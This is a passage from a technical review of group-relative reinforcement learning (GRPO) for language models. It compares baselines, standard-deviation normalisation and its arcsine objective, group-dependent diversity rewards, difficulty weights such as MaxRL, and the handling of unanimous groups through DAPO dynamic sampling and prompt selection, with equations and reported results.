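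They also argue for the change on the grounds that the group mean penalises rare successes by counting them in their own baseline. This is less convincing, because leaving each sample out of its own baseline multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor. With one success in eight, that factor is 8/7. The success's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1, but the failures' go from −0.125 to −0.143, so the success gains nothing relative to them. On one benchmark subset, 31.6% of the resulting 14-billion-parameter model's kernels ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference code, against 28.6% for GPT-5. But training also included new rewards and a correction for stability, so the result does not show how much the new baseline helped.

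Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lin and colleagues note that this biases the update, because the standard deviation depends on every completion, including the one being scored. With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update for one prompt still points along ∇p, but the factor multiplying ∇p now depends on the success rate p. For groups of eight, the factor is 1.86 at p = 0.5 and 2.47 at p = 0.05, whereas without the division it is 0.875 at every success rate. No single learning rate can correct for this variation. With graded rewards, the direction can change as well.

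Very small groups put the most strain on the argument. With two completions, the baseline is a single reward, and the noise from estimating p is about as large as the sampling noise that the oracle would have. The large-group theorems offer no reassurance here, and the smallest group in Zhou and colleagues' experiments had four completions. The scale factor itself causes no trouble in this case if rewards are right-or-wrong. A mixed pair has mean-centred advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division restores the leave-one-out values of 1 and −1. (A separate dispute concerns bias in the advantages once unanimous groups are set aside.)

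### Rewards that depend on the other completions

The derivation of (G − 1)/G assumed that one completion's reward is independent of the others. This holds for an answer checker, but not for a reward that encourages variety. DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies the quality of each completion by its average distance in meaning from the rest of the group. Other methods penalise answers that are common in the group, or reward a group for matching a target distribution. Under these methods, a completion affects the rewards of the others in its group, so its baseline depends on it even when its own reward is left out, as in RLOO.

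Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequence. For a completion y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other completions can expect when y is in the group. The expected update is then proportional to the average of

(own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The true gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1, because raising another completion's reward raises the average as much as raising one's own. A baseline that does not use the group's rewards gives α = 0. GRPO without the division and RLOO both have α = −1/(G − 1), because they subtract the average of the other rewards. They therefore reward a completion for lowering the others' scores, which Gao and colleagues describe as a zero-sum tournament. For an ordinary checker, ext(y) is the same for every completion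 and drops out, so the problem does not arise.

Subtracting the group mean can give an advantage the wrong sign. Suppose three of four completions give answer A, with quality 1, and the fourth gives answer B, with quality 0.2. Each also receives a bonus equal to the share of the other three that differ from it. The rewards are 1.33 for each A and 1.2 for B, and the group mean is 1.3. GRPO therefore gives B an advantage of −0.1 and makes it less likely. But without B, the group would be three identical answers with an average reward of 1.0, so B raised the average by 0.3.

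In a group of two completions, each is equally far from the other, so both get the same diversity bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Two different good answers then receive zero advantage, just like two copies of one good answer. If the reward is quality multiplied by diversity, the distance only magnifies the difference in quality, so a stronger diversity term pushes harder towards the single best answer. Larger groups help only partly, because in a group of G a symmetric pairwise bonus keeps (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its proper weight in the update. That fraction is 1/3 for groups of four, 3/7 for eight and always less than half.

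Increasing the bonus sometimes compensates. For symmetric bonuses, tripling the coefficient compensates exactly with groups of four, but no coefficient works with groups of two. For DARLING's product of quality and distance, no coefficient gives the exact gradient at any group size. In Gao and colleagues' calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best coefficient recovered 11% of the optimal objective with two completions, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

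Their own correction, Team-GRPO, compares the group with what it would have been without the completion. Let R be the total reward of a set of completions, calculated as if that set were the whole group. The advantage of completion i is

Aᵢ = R(group) − G/(G − 1) · R(group without i)

This equals G times the change the completion causes in the average reward. In the example, B gets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 instead of −0.1. The second term does not depend on completion i, so it is a valid baseline. For pairwise rewards, the calculation reuses distances the trainer already has, but if a judge scores the whole set, it needs G extra judgements. With two completions, the remaining set has only one member, so there is no diversity to measure, and Team-GRPO substitutes an estimate from that member and the rest of the batch.

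Others had already repaired the baseline for particular rewards. *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning* (2026) recomputes the other samples' scores as if the current one had not been drawn. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) does the same for generated videos. Both corrections make the baseline independent of the current sample again. A designer must still choose whether to credit a completion for its neighbours' gains, and might reasonably prefer α = 0 to α = 1. Gao and colleagues answer that GRPO's negative α serves neither aim.

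They tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. One experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward favoured matching that country's distribution of answers. Before training, the squared error on unseen questions was 0.197. After 200 steps, with 256 completions per step in every run, it was:

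| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 0.131 | not run | not run |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two completions, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, as Gao and colleagues had predicted, and ended up further from human opinion than the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help (0.508). Poly-EPO, which estimates the same gradient as Team-GRPO, reached nearly the same errors with groups of four and eight. This suggests that the gain comes from following the right gradient rather than from another detail of Team-GRPO.

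The second experiment used NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each open-ended prompt. It counts the distinct answers and computes a utility score that includes an answer's quality only when the answer is new. The training reward was the same type as DARLING's.

| Method | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
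| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

The model trained by GRPO with groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten responses to a request for a random prime below 50, while Team-GRPO's model gave six different primes in ten responses. But GRPO's first answers were better at both group sizes, so someone who needs only one good answer per prompt would get slightly worse answers by switching to Team-GRPO.

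## Dividing by the standard deviation: the case against and the case for

When GRPO only subtracts the group mean from each reward, it maximises the average success rate over all prompts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes this objective by enlarging the advantages most for prompts whose completions are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions count for more than in the plain objective. They note that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales every prompt equally. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), omits the division.

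Dr. GRPO also omits GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each completion. That averaging penalises long wrong answers less per token, so it can make wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with rewards of 0 and 1, then testing it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under GRPO, completions kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter, without worsening reasoning performance.

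Token averaging alone could explain these effects on length. Since Dr. GRPO drops both normalisations at once, the experiment can't show whether per-prompt division harms accuracy. Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians. This shows that training can go well without the division, but not that the division would have hurt. The case against the division therefore rests mainly on the argument about what training should maximise.

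### The update for one group

For right-or-wrong rewards, a short calculation gives the exact effect of the division. Let s, without a subscript, be the standard deviation of the rewards in a group with k correct completions out of G:

s = √(k(G − k))/G

Write g₊ for the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the correct completions and g₋ for its average over the incorrect ones. Subtracting the group mean gives each correct completion an advantage of (G − k)/G and each incorrect one −k/G. The update, averaged over the group, is then

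(1/G) · [k · (G − k)/G · g₊ − (G − k) · k/G · g₋] = k(G − k)/G² · (g₊ − g₋) = s² · (g₊ − g₋)

Dividing every advantage by s leaves

s · (g₊ − g₋)

Both versions move the model from the incorrect completions towards the correct ones, and the division changes only the size of the update. Bay and Yearick call the second formula the group-standard-deviation identity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already written the updates in both forms in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. The formulas hold for any mixed group and any model if training makes one update per batch and we leave out the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens.

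For groups of eight, the multipliers are:

| Correct completions | Without division (s²) | With division (s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3.02 times |
| 2 or 6 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.31 times |
| 3 or 5 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 2.07 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 times |

A group with one success thus gains more from the division than an evenly split group does, but it still has the smaller multiplier. Its push is 44% as long as that of an evenly split group without the division and 66% as long with it, if g₊ − g₋ has about the same length in both groups. The phrase "difficulty bias" can suggest that extreme prompts come to dominate training, and for any single mixed group the opposite is true. (In a unanimous group s is zero, and the variant DAPO discards such groups.)

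### From multipliers to difficulty weights

The difficulty weight describes the same effect from another angle. It is the factor that multiplies ∇p, the gradient of the prompt's success rate, in the expected update. To find it, note that the correct completions have total probability p and that their contributions π · ∇ log π add up to ∇p. Their average gradient is therefore ∇p/p. By the same argument, the average for the incorrect completions is −∇p/(1 − p), and the difference is

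∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/(p(1 − p))

In a large group, k/G is close to p, so s² is close to p(1 − p). Multiplying by s² gives ∇p, so the weight on ∇p is 1 at every success rate. Multiplying by s gives ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), so the weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.59 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and 10 at p = 0.01.

A prompt at p = 0.05 can have more than twice the weight of one at p = 0.5 and still move the model less, because its success rate changes less when the parameters change. Suppose each prompt has a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of p is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Multiplying each slope by the prompt's weight gives 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.22 at p = 0.05.

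The weighting is less extreme in small groups. When p is close to zero, almost every mixed group has exactly one success, and the weight approaches √(G − 1) instead of growing without limit. For groups of eight, the weight ranges from 1.86 at p = 0.5 to at most 2.65 at the extremes, a ratio of only 1.4. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 completions are enough to reach 95% of the large-group weight at p = 0.5, but 69 are needed at p = 0.05. Analyses that assume very large groups therefore overstate the difficulty bias of a typical run.

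### The arcsine objective

The main reply to Liu and colleagues is that the division gives GRPO a different objective, and that the new objective is coherent. Any weight that depends only on p is the derivative of some function of p, so following the weighted gradient means climbing that function. For the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), the function is

2 arcsin(√p)

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived this result independently in October 2025. Zhou and colleagues later credited it to Davis and Recht, while Bay and Yearick credited Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The function rises steadily from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1. Its average, like that of the plain success rate, is highest when a model solves every prompt every time.

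Davis and Recht show that small groups have a coherent objective too. For every rule in which a completion's advantage depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other completions in the group are correct, they find the function of p that the expected update climbs. GRPO's function approaches the arcsine form as groups grow. Many implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger ε moves the function back towards plain p.

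The two objectives weight gains on different prompts differently. Raising the success rate on an easy prompt from 95% to 96% adds 0.048 to the arcsine objective, while raising it on a harder prompt from 50% to 52% adds only 0.040. If a model could make only one of these changes, GRPO with very large groups would favour the first, although the second produces twice as many additional correct answers. Anyone who cares only about average accuracy therefore has reason to side with Liu and colleagues.

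The arcsine function does have a statistical rationale, as a variance-stabilising transform long used to analyse proportions. With 100 attempts at a prompt, the measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 2.2 points at p = 0.05. After the transform, the standard error is about 0.1 in both cases. A rise from 5% to 7.4% then counts as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, since each is about one standard error. However, equal measurement error on every prompt does not by itself make a good training goal. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open which properties of an objective lead to good training.

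Mroueh (2025) had studied the same normalisation seven months earlier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, though without deriving the arcsine objective. He showed that in large groups a correct completion has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 these are 3 and −0.33, and at p = 0.9 they are 0.33 and −3, so training strongly reinforces rare successes on hard prompts and strongly penalises rare failures on easy ones. Subtracting the mean already produces this nine-to-one ratio, giving 0.9 and −0.1 at p = 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation makes both numbers larger without changing their ratio.

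Mroueh also proved that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's. In his idealised version, each round of training finds the best possible model given the latest advantages. The new log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), are then the reference model's log-odds plus the difficulty weight divided by the strength of the penalty. Without division by the standard deviation, the weight would be 1, which is still positive, so the success rate would also rise. In his experiment, a model with half a billion parameters improved from 21% to 37.5% on GSM8K test questions, but he did not compare this with a run that omitted the division by the standard deviation.

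Davis and Recht derive the arcsine objective but see no reason to prefer it or any other transform to plain p. With only one training question, maximizing any increasing function of p would be the same problem. With many questions and a flexible enough model, all these functions still share the same best solution. They compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. The choice still affects the path training takes and the compromises it makes when the model can't solve every question.

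### Whether the division helps on hard prompts

The practical argument for the division is that it speeds up learning on hard prompts. Consider the earlier model with one adjustable number per prompt, with large groups and small steps. Without the division, a prompt that starts at p = 0.01 takes 22 times as long to reach p = 0.5 as one that starts at 0.25. With the division, it takes 8.5 times as long. These ratios don't depend on the learning rate.

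Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, generalise this argument using curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Training can safely take longer steps where curvature is low. In the one-number model, the curvature of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), whose magnitude never exceeds the reward variance p(1 − p). A prompt whose rewards vary little therefore has low curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step there. Ge and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this gives a better convergence rate than REINFORCE without normalisation.

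They confirmed the link between curvature and reward variance on GSM8K and MATH. But with 7-billion-parameter models, the normalisation schemes they compared were statistically indistinguishable, so the faster rate made no measurable difference. This fits their theory, which predicts a gain only when prompts differ enough from one another.

How much the division redistributes training depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. The table shows the share of the total update, or gradient mass, that comes from two ranges of difficulty when groups are very large.

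| Success rate | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| From 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The calculation assumes that g₊ − g₋ has the same length on every problem, which may not be true for a language model. The shift is also much smaller in groups of eight, where Bay and Yearick measured the extreme prompts' share as 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

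Those last figures come from a simulation without a language model. It had 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own adjustable number θ and a starting success rate drawn from the Big-Math data. Bay and Yearick trained them for 150 steps with groups of eight. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick describe Dr. GRPO as stalling on the hardest prompts, but a rise to 0.88 suggests that it was just slower.

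Two features of the simulation favour the division. Since s is never more than 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, so if both runs used the same learning rate, some of GRPO's lead comes from larger steps. More importantly, the artificial prompts share no parameters, so extra weight on one prompt does not harm the others. The simulation therefore leaves out the competition between prompts that makes the choice of objective matter. Bay and Yearick call a full language-model run that logs these quantities the natural next test, and they leave open whether more weight on the hardest prompts improves performance beyond the training set.

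### One standard deviation for the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise. It keeps the group mean as the baseline but divides by the standard deviation of all the resulting advantages in the batch, which may hold 1,024 completions. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor.

Suppose a batch consists of two groups of eight, one with a single success and one evenly split. The variance of the advantages is the average of 0.109 and 0.25, so their standard deviation is 0.424. The multipliers of g₊ − g₋ are:

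| Divisor | One correct of eight | Four correct of eight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.250 | 2.29 |
| Each group's own standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.500 | 1.51 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 0.258 | 0.590 | 2.29 |

Within a step, batch-wide division leaves the balance between prompts as it is in Dr. GRPO, but it also adjusts the step size automatically from one batch to the next. As a model gets better at its training problems, more groups become unanimous and contribute only zeros, so the batch's standard deviation falls. If nine groups in ten are unanimous and the tenth is evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.158. A correct completion in the split group then has an advantage of 3.16, compared with 1 under GRPO and 0.5 under Dr. GRPO. The few groups that still have mixed rewards late in training therefore get larger updates.

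Hu and colleagues make three arguments against per-group division. They first prove that it gives a biased estimate of a completion's advantage when rewards follow a normal distribution. An unusually good completion raises the standard deviation that divides its own advantage, which makes that advantage smaller. They count an estimate as unbiased only if its average equals the true deviation from the prompt's mean, so even division by a fixed number would fail their test. With right-or-wrong rewards, the bias amounts to the difficulty weight.

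Their further warning that advantages explode when a group's rewards are similar, because the standard deviation approaches zero, overstates the danger. No normalised advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight completions. The real problem is that, with graded rewards, per-group division can turn a trivial difference, which may be an accident of grading, into a full-sized update. If seven essays score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.71, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation keeps the update small as long as other groups in the batch have rewards that vary more.

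They also argue that GRPO encourages overfitting, because a completion only has to beat others for the same prompt. To check this, they trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and tested it on AIME 2025. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training questions and 0.0% on the new ones, or 0.4% with 16 attempts per question. REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% on the training questions and 2.5% on the new ones, or 40.0% with 16 attempts. But this version of REINFORCE++ also used the batch mean instead of the group mean as its baseline, so the result can't be attributed to the change of divisor.

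Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to solve competition problems by writing and running Python code. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation gave an average accuracy of 24.1% on five benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from AIME 2025 (27.2% against 21.9%), while GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. But the two runs also used different estimates of the KL penalty, which may account for part of the gap. Hu and colleagues cite a large outside comparison, ScaleRL, which rated batch-wide division only "slightly superior".

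### Other difficulty weights

The argument about hard prompts supports the extra weight GRPO gives them, but not the extra weight it gives easy prompts. The weighting is symmetrical, so a prompt the model solves 95% of the time gets the same boost as one it solves 5% of the time. Several methods raise the weight of hard prompts but not easy ones.

The general recipe from Thrampoulidis and colleagues is to choose a function F of the success rate and multiply each reward, after subtracting the group mean, by the slope of F at k/G. In large groups, training with these weights maximises the average of F. The change takes about one line in existing GRPO code. The table lists the main choices of F, with their weights in large groups.

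| Treatment of the mean-centred reward | Objective | Weight at p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it is | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by standard deviation | 2 arcsin(√p) | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| Divide by standard deviation, multiply by 1 − k/G | arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)) | 4.36 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Divide by group mean | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Divide by variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21.1 | 4 | 21.1 |

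F-GRPO with γ = 1 uses the factor in the third row, 1 − k/G. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who call this rule skew-R, interpret it as adding the regulariser √(p(1 − p)). This term is largest at p = 0.5, so it weakens the pressure to reach perfect accuracy on prompts that the model already solves most of the time. They point out that Kimi 1.5's developers achieved essentially the same weighting by sampling prompts in proportion to 1 − k/G, without changing the advantages.

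Dividing by the group mean gives a weight of 1/p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose this under the name MaxRL. They start from the observation that ordinary supervised training maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and argue that reinforcement learning should do the same when an answer is simply right or wrong. The logarithm can be written as a series:

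log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that n attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@n. Maximising log p therefore means maximising pass@1 plus half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so Tajwar and colleagues call it a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

A finite group captures only part of the series. Averaging ∇ log π over the correct completions alone, and skipping groups without any, gives exactly the first G terms on average. The practical version also subtracts a baseline and loses one term. Its weight is

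(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p

For groups of eight, the weight at p = 0.05 is 6.0, far below the 20 in the table but still three times the weight at p = 0.5. Sampling more completions per prompt therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in plain reinforcement learning it only reduces noise.

MaxRL's effect on single groups is much stronger than GRPO's. The multiplier of g₊ − g₋ becomes 1 − k/G, which is 0.875 for a group with one success in eight, 0.5 for an evenly split group and 0.125 for a group with seven successes. The lone success gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. Unlike under GRPO, the hardest mixed groups move the model most, so a lucky success on a hard prompt has a large effect.

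Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL outperformed both RLOO and GRPO in every setting they tested. On mathematical reasoning, when a perfect checker picked out a correct answer from repeated attempts, MaxRL used those attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO. This gain is expected because MaxRL's objective is a mixture of pass@n.

Davis and Recht had questioned the maximum-likelihood argument a few months earlier. They found that training only on correct completions maximises a function close to log p, but they saw no rigorous reason to prefer the logarithm. They thought it could be naturally interpreted as maximum likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues address this by treating the final answer as the output and the reasoning as a hidden intermediate step. This works well for a mathematics problem with one numerical answer, but is less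 natural for a programming task that many different programs solve.

Other papers have reached similar weights by different means. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) describes DARS, which samples more completions for hard prompts, and shows that one of its schedules has the same expected objective as MaxRL. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs a family of objectives for finite groups, with weights ranging from a flat 1 to 1/p, so a trainer could choose a weighting in between.

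*ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on questions that it generates itself, uses the 1/p weight, dividing by the group mean for theoretical reasons. In early exploratory runs, there was no large or consistent difference in final performance between this and dividing by the standard deviation, though those runs were not a controlled comparison.

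## Groups in which every completion scores the same: discard them or learn from them

Every difficulty weight discussed so far multiplies the difference between a group's correct and incorrect completions. A group whose completions all score the same has no such difference, so the weights have no effect on it. Each completion's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, which is 0 − 0 = 0 if all eight completions are wrong and 1 − 1 = 0 if all eight are right. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to the divisor, so the normalized advantage is still zero.

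Apart from any KL penalty, a prompt whose completions all score the same has no effect on the model in that step, yet its completions still take time to generate. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating completions took about half the time of each training step in preliminary experiments. Some researchers want to replace these groups with more useful ones, while others try to learn from them.

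### How often groups are unanimous

The probability that a group of G completions is unanimous is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all completions are correct, and the second is the chance that all are wrong. Bay and Yearick averaged this over the Big-Math problems, again using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts.

| Group size | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 or 0.95 | Big-Math |
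|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 66% | 44% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 44% | 32% |
| 32 | under 0.01% | 19% | 23% |
| 64 | under 0.01% | 4% | 17% |

With groups of eight, 44% of Big-Math prompts would provide no learning signal in a given step. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figure, 43%. This share falls slowly as groups get larger, because many of the problems are very easy or very hard for this model.

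Bay and Yearick assume that 11.2% of the problems give unanimous groups at any group size, because the model either never solved them or always did. This is too pessimistic, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time. Some of these problems would yield a mixed group if the trainer sampled enough completions.

The share of unanimous groups also changes during training. Le and colleagues found that it ranged from roughly 30% to 99% of each batch in two GRPO runs. All-wrong groups are most common at the start, and all-correct ones accumulate as the model improves. But in an experiment with 16 completions per prompt, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that all-wrong groups fell only from nearly 45% of groups early in training to about 35% at the end.

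### The group-size law

Unanimous groups also explain why small groups weaken GRPO's updates on hard prompts. A group's update is proportional to s, the standard deviation of its rewards, and the average of s is lower in small groups than its large-group value of √(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick call the ratio of this average to the large-group value the fidelity, and approximate it by

fidelity ≈ 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

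Reaching a fidelity of 1 − ε therefore takes about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) completions. They derive this for the simple model with one adjustable number per prompt. The exact group sizes are:

| Success rate | 90% fidelity | 95% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The approximation is too low for prompts with p near 0 or 1, where it understates the effect of unanimous groups. At p = 0.05, it gives 53 completions for 95% fidelity instead of 69.

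With groups of eight, the fidelity is 0.93 at p = 0.5 but only 0.54 at p = 0.05. Unanimous groups account for the whole shortfall at p = 0.05. They make up two thirds of the groups and contribute nothing, while the mixed groups have an average multiplier of 0.35, well above the large-group value of 0.22.

The law applies only to GRPO with division by the standard deviation. Without the division, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times ∇p at every success rate, so 20 completions give 95% of the large-group update on any prompt. Unanimous groups are just as frequent, but the mixed groups make up for them exactly on average. The unanimous groups still waste computation and add noise, but they don't weaken the updates on hard prompts relative to easy ones. Even with the division, a trainer has to weigh getting closer to the large-group update against covering more prompts, since 69 completions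 of one hard prompt take as much computation as groups of eight for eight or nine prompts.

### Discarding unanimous groups: DAPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced the best-known way of replacing unanimous groups, which they call dynamic sampling. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate a group of completions for each. Their main run used 512 prompts and 16 completions per prompt.
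2. Grade the completions, and discard every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. Put the mixed groups in a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, draw more prompts and repeat.
4. Once the buffer is full, compute the usual GRPO advantages and update the model.

Yu and colleagues wanted to keep the number of useful groups constant. In ordinary GRPO, more groups become all-correct as training proceeds, so fewer prompts contribute to each update and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier. At Big-Math's rate of 44% of groups with identical scores, a batch of 512 prompts would contain about 287 mixed groups, and it would take about 914 prompts to get 512.

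"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding changes to GRPO one at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per question.

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore completions cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + allow larger increases in token probabilities | 38 |
| + penalise excessive length gradually | 41 |
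| + weight all tokens in the batch equally | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

DAPO's final score beat the 47 that DeepSeek had reached with the same base model, and DAPO took half as many training steps. Dynamic sampling gave the largest single increase, and later papers often cite it as DAPO's most important component.

The table shows that dynamic sampling added eight points to a recipe that already had the other four changes. It does not show what dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO, because the changes may interact. For example, the second change keeps the model's answers more varied, which probably affects how many groups are mixed. The table also does not rank the changes, since adding them in a different order could have given different increases. Each recipe has only one score, and AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so eight points amount to 2.4 questions.

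In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested dynamic sampling while keeping the rest of GRPO fixed, running each version three times with groups of eight. Dynamic sampling improved accuracy by less than a point in all four comparisons. On six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 38.5% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 48.1% to 48.7% with a 4-billion-parameter one. On logic puzzles, the gains were 0.6 and 0.5 points, respectively. The effect may be larger in long runs with bigger models, such as those by Yu and colleagues.

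### The cost of extra sampling

Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not make training slower. In a system that waits for every completion before updating, a few very long completions take up most of the generation time, and the system can generate the extra ones during that time. They also found that the model needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. But their argument covers only elapsed time. The system still has to generate the extra completions, which matters when the hardware is already fully occupied.

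Another approach uses less compute by predicting which groups will be unanimous and skipping those prompts before generating any completions. GRESO, a 2025 method, makes this prediction from each prompt's reward history. It usually skips a prompt whose recent groups were unanimous, but sometimes tries it again. Le and colleagues compared GRESO and dynamic sampling with ordinary GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH and an 8-billion-parameter model on DAPO-Math-17k, a harder set.

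| Method | 1.7B: completions used | 1.7B: accuracy | 8B: completions used | 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00× | 31.1% | 1.00× | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited completions | 1.00× | 30.6% | 1.53× | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 2.45× | 32.9% | 5.29× | 49.6% |
| GRESO, same number of updates | 1.58× | 32.4% | 3.99× | 49.0% |

Dynamic sampling beat GRPO only with the smaller model, and only by using more than twice as many completions. GRESO achieved most of that gain with fewer completions. The 35.1% result comes from an extreme case with the larger model, which solved only about 2% of the problems in its first batches, so filling a batch took about 50 times as many completions as usual. The model had received only 32 updates when the run ended, against 1,056 under GRPO. Batches take fewer completions to fill as the model learns to solve more problems,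 so this comparison stopped dynamic sampling in the phase when each update required the most completions.

The results are more favourable to dynamic sampling in Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which artificial prompts share no parameters. Dynamic sampling raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts faster than either GRPO or Dr. GRPO, but it needed 3.5 times as many completions.

### Predicting which prompts to skip

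Methods for choosing prompts in advance differ mainly in where their information comes from. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, surveys many of them. GRESO reuses rewards that training has already produced, so its predictions are nearly free. VIGOR generates a few trial completions for each prompt and uses the spread of their rewards to decide how many more to sample. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out a weakness of methods that rely on past rewards. They know nothing at the start of training, so they have to pay for some unanimous groups before they can avoid others. (Choosing prompts also changes what the model learns to maximise, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows.)

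A prompt's current success rate is also a poor guide to its future usefulness. Some hard prompts become solvable during training, while others never do. Ellison and colleagues tried to tell them apart with a short trial run. Their method, Aperture, first trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts. It then gives every prompt in the full set four attempts by the original model and four by the trained copy, and estimates the success rates p₀ and p₁. The prompt's score is

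[1 − p₁^G − (1 − p₁)^G] · [(1 − p₀)^G − (1 − p₁)^G]

or zero if the success rate fell. The first factor is the probability that the trained copy would produce a mixed group. The second is the drop in the probability of an all-wrong group.

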